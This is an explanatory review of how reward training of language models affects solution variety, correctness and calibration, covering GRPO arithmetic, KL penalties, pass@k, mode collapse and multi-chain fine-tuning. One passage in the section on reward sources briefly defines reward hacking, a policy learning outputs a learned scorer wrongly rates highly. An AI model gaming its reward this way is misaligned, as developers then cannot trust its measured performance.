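# Can reward training make language models reason in more varied ways, and what does it risk?

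## What reward training is and how variety, correctness and calibration are measured

Reward training is a stage in building a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. The model answers questions, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Many of the questions have more than one good solution. For example, the distance from the point (0, 0) to the line 3x + 4y = 25 can be found by algebra or by geometry. The algebraic solution substitutes y = (25 − 3x)/4 into x² + y², the squared distance, and completes the square. The smallest value is 25, at x = 3, so the distance is 5. The geometric solution uses the right-angled triangle enclosed by the line and the two axes, which has legs 25/3 and 25/4 and hypotenuse 125/12. The distance is the height of that triangle above its hypotenuse, which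 equals the product of the legs divided by the hypotenuse, and this is also 5.

A model that uses algebra in every attempt can get the same full score as one that uses algebra in half its attempts and geometry in the other half. Researchers say the second model has a wider range of solutions. Several groups have reported that reward training moves models away from such mixtures. Some have proposed countering this with a diversity reward, a part of the score that is higher when solutions differ more.

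The most practical reason to want a mixture of approaches is that it helps with search, in which developers draw many attempts and keep one that a program recognises as right. If every attempt uses the same approach, and that approach includes a step the model usually gets wrong, extra attempts help little. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models by building candidate sets of equal size that differed only in how many approaches they covered. Sets with more approaches gained more from selection. But when they trained a model to look for several approaches, accuracy rose mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

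Variety also matters during training. If a model never samples a correct solution to a problem, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and learning on that problem stalls (*Self-Evolution Reasoner*, 2026). *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model with less varied responses discovers fewer new strategies.

Some problems have several right answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and might reasonably order both a blood count and a urine test. A model that names appendicitis in every attempt leaves out the kidney stone, which the doctor also needs to consider.

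### From imitation to reward

Most current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A complete solution is the chain of thought plus the final answer. In the example, the substitution and the completed square are part of the chain of thought, and "5" is the final answer.

The model produces both parts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from scores. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The model is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. For any prompt, the policy also defines a probability distribution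 over complete responses.

Training usually starts with imitation. In instruction tuning, developers collect example responses to prompts, such as worked solutions, and adjust the policy to make each token of the examples more probable. Chaudhari and colleagues contrast this approach, which copies good behaviour without specifying what makes it good, with methods that express the goal as a numerical reward and optimise that reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, called rollouts, and is trained on a score for each one, so developers don't need example solutions.

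The usual objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model, normally the model before reward training. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that maximises an objective of this kind. Without their diversity term, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

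Suppose the reference model solves the distance problem correctly by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5, the best policy uses algebra correctly 62% of the time and geometry 21%, and gets the problem wrong 17% of the time. Algebra is still three times as common as geometry. In theory, then, the penalty preserves the proportions among equally good solutions but doesn't even them out. Without the penalty, any split between algebra and geometry is optimal as long as there are no errors.

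### Where the reward comes from

A reward model learned from preferences is a separate network that scores the quality of a response. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the network to score the preferred one higher. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which only the difference between two scores matters. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Such a model can grade responses that have no answer key, such as a story or a piece of advice.

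A learned judge or classifier handles a narrower question, such as whether two solutions are essentially the same. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one for maths by collecting solutions from eight models, having a large language model label pairs as equivalent or not, and training a smaller model on the labels. Lee and colleagues instead prompted a general-purpose language model to group correct solutions by approach. Neither method uses preferences between responses.

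An automatic check compares the final answer with the known one, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This result is called a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) cites as an advantage that such checks remove the need to train a reward model. They usually cover only the outcome, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer, 5, through two errors that cancel out gets the same 1 as a sound derivation.

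A single project can use all of these. Li and colleagues used a preference-trained reward model for chat prompts, a software library to check answers to maths problems, and learned classifiers to measure variety in both. The categories also overlap. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained its reward model on judgements from a rule about answer correctness. Lee and colleagues checked final answers with a small language model that was given the reference answer, because equivalent answers can be written differently. Liu and colleagues note that many writers call reward models "verifier models".

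Strictly, "reward-model training" means training the model that does the scoring, but people also use the phrase loosely for training a policy with a score from any of these sources. The source of the score matters because a learned score can be wrong in systematic ways, and a policy trained to raise it may learn to produce outputs that are wrongly scored highly. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. Automatic checks have loopholes too, but comparing an answer with a known number leaves fewer of them than using a network to judge whether two arguments differ.

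### One training step with four rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, is the method behind most current training with verifiable rewards. It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict the policy's expected reward.

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for the distance problem, and the check gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The step then runs as follows.

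1. Compute the mean score: 0.5.
2. Compute the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5.
3. Subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The results are the advantages: +1, +1, −1 and −1.
4. Give every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, and adjust the policy so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable. A limit on how much any token's probability can contribute to the step, together with the KL penalty, restrains the change.

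Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The advantages are then about ±0.87, but nothing else in the argument changes.

Each correct rollout receives +1, whatever method it used. If one of two correct rollouts used algebra and the other geometry, the training step reinforces both methods equally. If both used algebra, it reinforces algebra twice. A policy that already favours algebra will more often produce a group with two algebraic solutions.

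How much the model learns from a group of rollouts depends on how much their scores vary. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong scores, the reward-driven update equals the standard deviation of the group's scores times a contrast between the average correct and the average incorrect rollout. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.5 for two correct out of four and 0.43 for one out of four.

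When all four rollouts are correct, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The same happens when all four are wrong. Bay and Yearick call these silent groups. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts are silent. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves. A problem it solves 90% of the time produces a silent group of four in about 66% of cases. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable (2026)* describes how, as accuracy rises in training, most groups become almost always correct and most advantages shrink towards zero.

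A diversity reward changes this case. Suppose all four rollouts are correct, three by algebra and one by geometry, and the geometric one earns a bonus of 0.1 for being different. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. The geometric solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each algebraic solution gets −0.58. Because all four rollouts are correct, the bonus alone determines which way the rewards push the policy.

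When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, making the bonus smaller does not weaken its effect. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks both the differences between scores and their standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this cancellation for an added reward based on the model's token probabilities, and the same algebra applies to a reward for variety. In a group that mixes right and wrong answers, the size of the bonus does matter, because differences in correctness then account for most of the standard deviation.

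Whether this is a benefit or a hazard depends on the quality of the bonus. *DSDR* (2026) presents it as a benefit because a bonus restricted to correct rollouts restores a learning signal to groups that would otherwise have none. But *GDEPO* (2026) proves that once a training reward has several components, a correct rollout can receive a negative advantage, as the three algebraic solutions did here. Li and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation, arguing that it magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless differences in learned scores. Without that division, the advantages in the example would be +0.075 and −0.025. The weight of the bonus would again affect their size, but the bonus would still be the only reward that distinguished the four rollouts.

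Agreement also doesn't prove correctness when there is no answer key. Gwak and Ritter rewarded rollouts for matching the majority answer. In that setting, every rollout in a group can give the same wrong answer, and an added reward would then favor some wrong rollouts over others.

### Correctness in one attempt and in many

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

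pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem with p = 0.2 has a pass@8 of 83%.

Researchers don't know p in practice, so they draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that k responses chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one. If two of four responses are correct, one of the six possible pairs contains no correct response, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6. Li and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 128.

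A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, and this average can differ between models with the same pass@1. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With four attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 94%.

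For this reason Li and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as a sign of diversity, but it is an indirect one. Two policies that each solve the distance problem half the time have the same pass@k, even if one uses only algebra and the other alternates between algebra and geometry. A high pass@k also helps a user only if there is a way to pick out the correct response. Without a checker, the user needs another rule, such as taking the most frequent answer, which fails when a wrong answer is more common.

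### Variety in wording, in strategy and in the final answer

Two solutions can differ in how they look, in how they work or in what they conclude. Surface diversity is variation in wording, notation or layout. A second algebraic solution to the distance problem adds little except surface diversity if it just solves for x instead of y and lists its steps as bullet points.

Approach-level diversity is variation in the strategies that correct solutions use to reach the answer. Lee and colleagues, who introduced the term, count two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. Deciding whether two solutions share an approach takes judgement, and two annotators with engineering-related degrees agreed on 80% of 80 pairs of correct solutions.

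The same researchers measure this variety with approach coverage, or cov@N, which is the expected number of distinct strategies among N correct solutions. A policy whose correct solutions are all algebraic has a cov@2 of 1. If three quarters are algebraic and one quarter geometric, two random solutions differ 37.5% of the time, so cov@2 is 1.375. An even split gives 1.5. The measure rises with the number of strategies and with how evenly the policy uses them. It counts only correct solutions, so a policy can't raise it by producing a variety of wrong ones.

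Measures of variety that take fewer resources compare text. They count shared word sequences, or convert each solution into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measure the distance between the lists. Researchers disagree about how well these measures track differences in strategy.

Variety in the final answer is a separate matter. The distance problem has one right answer, so a policy that offers 5, 6 and 7 gets at least two wrong. But several different answers can be correct in DDXPlus, a medical dataset whose cases can have more than one acceptable diagnosis. Puri and colleagues trained models to list three conditions for each patient in it. For programming tasks, they counted two programs as distinct when their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differed. This is stricter than comparing the raw text, but two programs with different trees may still implement the same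 idea.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers and eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy across confidence levels. The answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 0.3, then gives ten more at 50% confidence and gets five right, a gap of 0. Its ECE is 0.15.

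The Brier score can be calculated for a single answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability that the answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

A model can have a perfect ECE without a perfect Brier score. If a model assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time, its ECE is 0, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its Brier score is 0.25, whereas a model that gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0.

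The Brier score also gives the best expected result when a model reports its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting certainty gives 0.30, and lower is better. This property makes the score usable as a training reward. Puri and colleagues subtract a Brier term from the reward for correctness, which penalizes overconfident guesses in a way that a plain right-or-wrong reward does not.

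A model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Stated confidence is a number the model writes down, such as "tuberculosis, 0.40" in a list of possible diagnoses. Sample-frequency confidence is how often the model gives an answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten rollouts end in 5, the confidence in 5 is 70%. A model can write "90%" beside an answer that it gives in only half its attempts, so a result about one kind of confidence does not carry over to the other.

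Reward training affects a model's stated confidence and its sample-frequency confidence in different ways. Sample-frequency confidence is based on how often rollouts agree on the final answer. A policy that always gives the same final answer to a given question therefore has a sample-frequency confidence of 100% on every question. If it is right on 70% of questions, its calibration error by this measure is 0.3, regardless of the confidence it states in its responses. A policy that alternates between algebra and geometry on a problem but always arrives at 5 also has a sample-frequency confidence of 100% on that problem. Varying the strategy changes this kind of confidence only if it changes how often the rollouts agree on the final answer.

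## The case that reward training narrows the range of solutions

Sceptics argue that better tuning will not stop reward training from narrowing a model's solutions, because the narrowing follows from what the training maximises. They start from the policy that strikes the best balance between average reward and the KL penalty. It gives a response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

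Here π_ref is the reference model, R is the reward, β is the penalty's weight, and Z rescales the probabilities.

### How reward gaps change the mixture

This example uses the same distance problem and reference model as before (algebra 0.30, geometry 0.10, wrong 0.60) but a weaker penalty, β = 0.2. A correct answer earns 1, so its probability is multiplied by exp(5), or about 148. A wrong answer earns 0, so its probability is multiplied by 1. The three weights are 44.5, 14.8 and 0.6, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Wrong answers have almost disappeared, and algebra is still three times as common as geometry.

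Now suppose the rewards come from a reward model that gives algebra 1 and geometry only 0.8, perhaps because the people who compared solutions found algebra easier to follow. Geometry's weight drops to 0.10 × exp(4), or about 5.5, and the probabilities become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The ratio of algebra to geometry is about 8:1. If β were 0.05, the same gap in reward would make the ratio about 164:1.

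GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their case on this arithmetic. Mode collapse is the concentration of probability on one kind of output. They prove that, for any two responses under the best policy,

log(ratio of probabilities) = log(ratio under the reference model) + (difference in reward)/β.

A small difference in reward therefore has an exponential effect on the probabilities. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely responses more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. When rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and training never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. For geometry to become as likely as algebra at β = 0.2, its reward would have to be about 0.22 higher. GX-Chen and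 colleagues conclude that under common settings the ideal solution is itself concentrated, so more computing power and better optimisation wouldn't restore variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse. It proves that the best policy gives some probability to every option the reference model does. The proof is sound, but an option with a probability of 10^-43 will never be sampled in practice.

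The argument that training narrows the range of solutions is weaker when rewards are equal than when they are unequal. In the first calculation, algebra made up three quarters of the correct solutions both before and after training, so approach coverage for two correct solutions (cov@2) stayed at 1.375. GX-Chen and colleagues still count such a policy as collapsed if one correct solution is far rarer than another, because they call a policy diverse only when every high-reward response has a high probability. But the reference model was already that lopsided, and training didn't make it more so. The ideal policy would also solve every problem more often than the reference model does, so its pass@k could not fall for any k. Real models do lose pass@k at large k, so either their rewards are unequal or they end up somewhere other than the ideal policy.

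### Rewards that favour familiar text

One source of unequal rewards is human preference data. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) described a "typicality bias" among the people who compare responses. As summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to favour responses to which base models (models before instruction tuning or reward training) assign higher probability, even when the responses were equally correct. A reward model that matched the annotators' preferences perfectly would have the same bias.

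Under this formula, even a slight bias toward likely responses can matter a lot. Suppose the reward for each response includes a bonus of 0.1 times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The best policy then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 0.1/β before applying the rest of the reward. At β = 0.2 the power is 1.5, and the 3:1 ratio between algebra and geometry becomes 5.2:1. At β = 0.05 the power is 3, and the ratio becomes 27:1.

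Matching the responses on correctness rules out the explanation that annotators prefer likelier text because it is more often right. They may still prefer it for its clarity, since clear, fluent writing is probably both more likely under a base model and more pleasant to read. Whether annotators are choosing familiarity or clarity, the policy is rewarded for text that is already likely under the base model. This bias applies only when the reward comes from a model trained on preferences, not from a check of the final answer.

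Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied the effect of a consistent gap in the training signal by training three models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Models trained by plain imitation chose that side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Training with a reward model or directly on preference pairs also shifted the default answers. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side.

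These experiments concern values, and Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the signal one-sided. They provide evidence about the effects of a gap in the signal, but not about how often maths training has one. They do suggest asking whether a model that has stopped using a reasoning strategy can still use it on request.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward leaves the mixture open

A verifiable reward gives every correct solution the same score of 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this creates a problem when there is no KL penalty, because the reward then has no single best policy. Every error-free mixture of algebraic and geometric solutions is equally good.

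A KL penalty breaks the tie between fully correct policies by favouring the one closest to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the distance problem, the filtered model uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. But some developers set the penalty to exactly zero, and the objective then no longer favours the filtered model over any other fully correct policy.

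The result then depends on the path training takes, and a small calculation shows where that path tends to lead. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each of the three outcomes (algebra, geometry, wrong) and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Training follows the slope of average reward, so each step changes an outcome's logit in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward. The average starts at 0.4, so algebra's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 units, geometry's rises by 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the logit for wrong answers falls by 0.24.

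Both strategies earn full marks, but training favours algebra because the policy tries it more often. By the time the policy is 99% accurate, it uses algebra about 95% of the time and geometry about 4%, a ratio of 24:1. The ideal policy with β = 0.2 is equally accurate but has a ratio of 3:1. A real language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so this calculation indicates the direction of the effect but can't predict its size. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in general. It attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward itself, whereas others blame too little exploration or too weak a penalty.

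A KL penalty would correct the drift if the policy could reach the filtered model, but Dymetman argues that it often can't. Producing one correct text over and over is easy, because the model only has to learn one next token at each position. Producing all the correct texts in their original proportions, and none of the incorrect ones, requires it to coordinate its choices at every point where texts branch. If training can't reach the filtered model and the penalty weight β is small, the most accurate policies it can reach tend to be concentrated on a few texts, and training moves towards those.

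Suppose the model solves the distance problem correctly in 90% of its algebraic attempts and 70% of its geometric ones. Because the policy can choose a strategy but can't predict which attempts will fail, algebra earns an average reward of 0.9 and geometry 0.7. If the model starts with three algebraic attempts for every geometric one, the best ratio of algebra to geometry at β = 0.2 is about 8:1, the same as when a reward model scored geometry lower. So even a perfect check of the final answer can favour the strategy that the model carries out more reliably. Some of this narrowing is useful because it raises pass@1.

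Dymetman tested the argument on an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs were the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, and the check accepted the nine whose first and last symbols matched. The policy's choice of third symbol depended only on the second, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. The six valid sequences with a different symbol in the middle had almost no probability left, though they account for about 49% of the filtered model's probability.

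Policies with the same limitation could stay much closer to the filtered model's proportions. But the one that Dymetman fitted for this purpose produced a valid sequence only 39% of the time, against 35% for the untrained model and nearly 100% for the collapsed policies, so keeping variety in this example meant losing most of the gain in correctness. More worryingly, a policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when the penalty was weak, because of the path that training took. Dymetman describes collapse in full-sized models as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee.

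### Trained models compared with their starting points

Early evidence of narrowing came from tasks without right answers. As Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Kirk and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters in 2023 to summarise text. They used imitation and then PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. PPO made the summaries less varied in wording and brought their embeddings closer together. This showed that reward training can make text more uniform, but a summary doesn't have a strategy in the way a proof does.

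A model may start to lose variety before any reward is involved. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass@1 rose while pass@k fell during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuned models can end up either less or more varied than the data they imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. When imitation does narrow a model's range of solutions, equal rewards and a KL penalty will at best preserve the resulting proportions.

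For reasoning, the main evidence compares pass@k before and after reward training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested models on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. They found that models trained with verifiable rewards had fallen behind their base models by the time each had made 1,024 attempts per problem. They argued that the training does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do.

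Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same crossing in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, on about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem, 20 passes through the data and no KL penalty. They then sampled 256 solutions to each test problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within k attempts on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems, and on the harder AIME 2025.

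| Test and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, after GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, after GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

With a single attempt, the trained model is clearly better, but the base model overtakes it by eight attempts on MATH-500 and by 16 on AIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap at 256 attempts is two problems. The drops are bigger on larger test sets. Training with REINFORCE, a simpler method, lowered pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) from 78.5% to 68.7% on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, and from 80.9% to 72.4% on the 272 problems of MinervaMath. Each figure comes from a single training run.

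Pass@k depends only on how often the policy is right, whatever strategies it uses, so these results imply less about strategies than they may seem to. Pass@256 falls only if the policy almost stops solving some problems. Narrowing could plausibly cause that if the policy learned to use algebra everywhere and then met problems that it could previously solve only by geometry, but a pass@k curve can't confirm this. Because these runs had no KL penalty, they are relevant to the drift in the logit calculation but can't test GX-Chen and colleagues' formula.

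Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied strategies more directly and reported a worse outcome, in which accuracy itself crashes late in training. This happened in two model families, Qwen and Phi, and under five training recipes, two of which penalised distance from a reference model. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates strengthen or weaken together. To check whether these groups are meaningful to humans, they had a language model label the methods in correct MATH-500 solutions. Solutions that used the same method were much more strongly linked in training than solutions that used different methods.

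Huang and colleagues' explanation combines two theorems. The first states that, under assumptions about step size and response length, training is very likely to concentrate almost all the probability for a problem on a single strategy for as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs for any given level of accuracy. As training removes strategies, the model eventually falls below this minimum and its accuracy collapses. They also prompted models to use particular strategies and concluded that the alternatives had become increasingly inaccessible, not just less used by default.

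They found an exception in GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where concentration need not lead to a crash. This fits the theory, which assumes that different questions rarely share an answer. In GPQA they often do, because every answer is one of four letters. The evidence that concentration comes before a crash is less direct. During training, Huang and colleagues tracked an index of how similar the updates from different rollouts were, and it crossed a warning threshold before accuracy fell. Similar updates may reflect a shared strategy, but the index doesn't identify strategies. Not every run ends in a crash, either. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 rose early in training and then levelled off, with no crash in 140 steps, while pass@256 declined.

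### Whether a falling pass@k means that nothing was learned

Yuan and colleagues accept that coverage falls but reject the conclusion that Yue and colleagues drew from it. Their argument starts from the small number of rollouts in each training step. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated chance of solving the problem is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^-15 of 1. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, though it can make the policy more reliable on a single attempt. It also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the policy already produces most often, which Yuan and colleagues call overtraining.

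By the end of the main run, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16% at the start. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes avoided much of this loss.

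Training can also let a model solve some new problems even when it solves fewer overall. On the three held-out tests (AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench), the base model solved 711 problems at least once in 256 attempts and failed every attempt on the other 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them but no longer solved 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114 problems, or 11.7% of the total.

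The evidence for the 152 losses is much firmer than the evidence for the 38 gains. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts may show no success in one batch of 256 and one success in the next, with no change in the model. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if the true success rate is unchanged, a single success across two batches falls in the later batch half the time, while five successes all fall there only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, 17 had at least two correct solutions and only three had at least five. Of the 152 lost problems, 91 had at least two correct solutions from the base model and 32 had at least five.

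Yuan and colleagues also tried updating the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder tests, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it. They take this as proof that reward training can extend what a model can solve. But the improvement may come from spreading probability back towards solutions that the base model already had. Many of the problems where all eight rollouts failed are ones the model can already solve given enough attempts. If a problem has a pass@256 of 99%, all eight rollouts will still fail 87% of the time. And since those rollouts include no correct solution to reinforce, the updates only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

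The overtraining analysis shows that a falling total is compatible with new abilities on some problems. It offers only weak evidence that such abilities appeared, since just 17 problems had repeated successes and only three of those had five or more. The analysis also gives sceptics reason to worry about ordinary training schedules, because it attributes most of the loss to updates that standard methods make by default.

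### Counting only the outputs that are good enough

The other main reply questions how researchers measure variety. A model that writes random characters would produce highly varied but useless text. Shypula and colleagues therefore count differences only among outputs that meet a quality standard. For 108 open-ended programming tasks, they counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs as different if their results differed on at least one input. For 100 creative-writing prompts, a language model judged both quality and similarity.

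They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by imitation, on preference pairs, or by reinforcement learning. Measures that ignored quality often showed less variety in the preference-trained models, as Kirk and colleagues had found. When only valid outputs counted, the preference-trained models were more varied than both the base models and the imitation-trained ones.

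Reward training can make a model's valid answers less varied while increasing the number of distinct valid answers it produces. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are valid and 18 of those do different things. A trained model also writes 100, of which 80 are valid and 40 of those do different things. The trained model has produced more than twice as many distinct working programs, although only half of its valid programs are distinct, against 90% for the base model. Shypula and colleagues observed this pattern in code. Preference-trained models' valid programs were less varied, but the models wrote so many more of them that they produced more distinct valid programs overall.

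The reply matters most to someone who will draw a modest number of outputs and use the good ones. The advantage can shrink as the number of samples grows, because a base model with a low success rate but a wide range keeps finding new outputs after a more uniform model has begun to repeat itself. The crossing pass@k curves show the same general pattern. Shypula and colleagues also compared models from different developers, so the training data varied as well as the training method. Their tasks give credit for variety in what a program computes, whereas algebraic and geometric solutions to the same math problem must reach the same answer.

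## The proposal to train one response to contain several solutions

If separate samples from a trained model tend to repeat one approach, a developer can ask for several approaches in a single response. For the distance problem, the model would work through the algebra, then the geometry, and then state the answer, 5. Unlike an independent sample, the second solution is written with the first in context, so the model can use the first to take a different route or correct an error.

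### Imitating several chains in one response

Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*, tried this with instruction tuning alone. Their prompt template has slots for the question, any multiple-choice options and a number k, which the user chooses. The response contains k labelled chains of thought followed by one final answer.

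To make the training data, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each question when prompted with each of four trigger phrases, such as "Let's think step by step". They kept only the chains of reasoning that reached the right answer, because including wrong ones had made early results worse. Each training response therefore held up to four correct chains, a limit that kept it within the models' maximum text length.

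The baseline used the same chains and questions, but with one chain per training example, so any difference in results should come from how the chains were arranged. Across four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, putting several chains in one response raised the average score on eight test sets by between 1.75 and 2.2 points. A 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through general instruction tuning did not improve, scoring 64.6 against the baseline's 64.9.

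Most of the benefit of longer responses came from the second chain. On development data, going from one chain to two added between 0.8 and 1.5 points. A third and fourth chain brought no steady gain except on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where scores rose up to three chains. LLaMA-2 7B achieved more than half of its improvement over the baseline when it wrote only one chain, so the new training format seems to have helped it in some way that didn't depend on writing alternatives.

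Puerto and colleagues attribute the gains to revision. They read 31 cases that LLaMA-2 7B got wrong with one chain and right with two. In 21 of them, the first chain was the same in both runs, and in 15 of those, the second chain reasoned differently from the first. But they picked these cases because the second chain had helped, so the count doesn't show how often the chains differ in general. They concede that training on different chains doesn't guarantee that the model will produce intrinsically different ones, and that a different chain isn't always desirable, since a correct solution needs no replacement.

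The results were mixed on tasks absent from the training data. Puerto and colleagues report no major deterioration, but on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, the 13-billion-parameter model scored between 53.5% and 56.5%, depending on k, while the baseline scored 62.5%.

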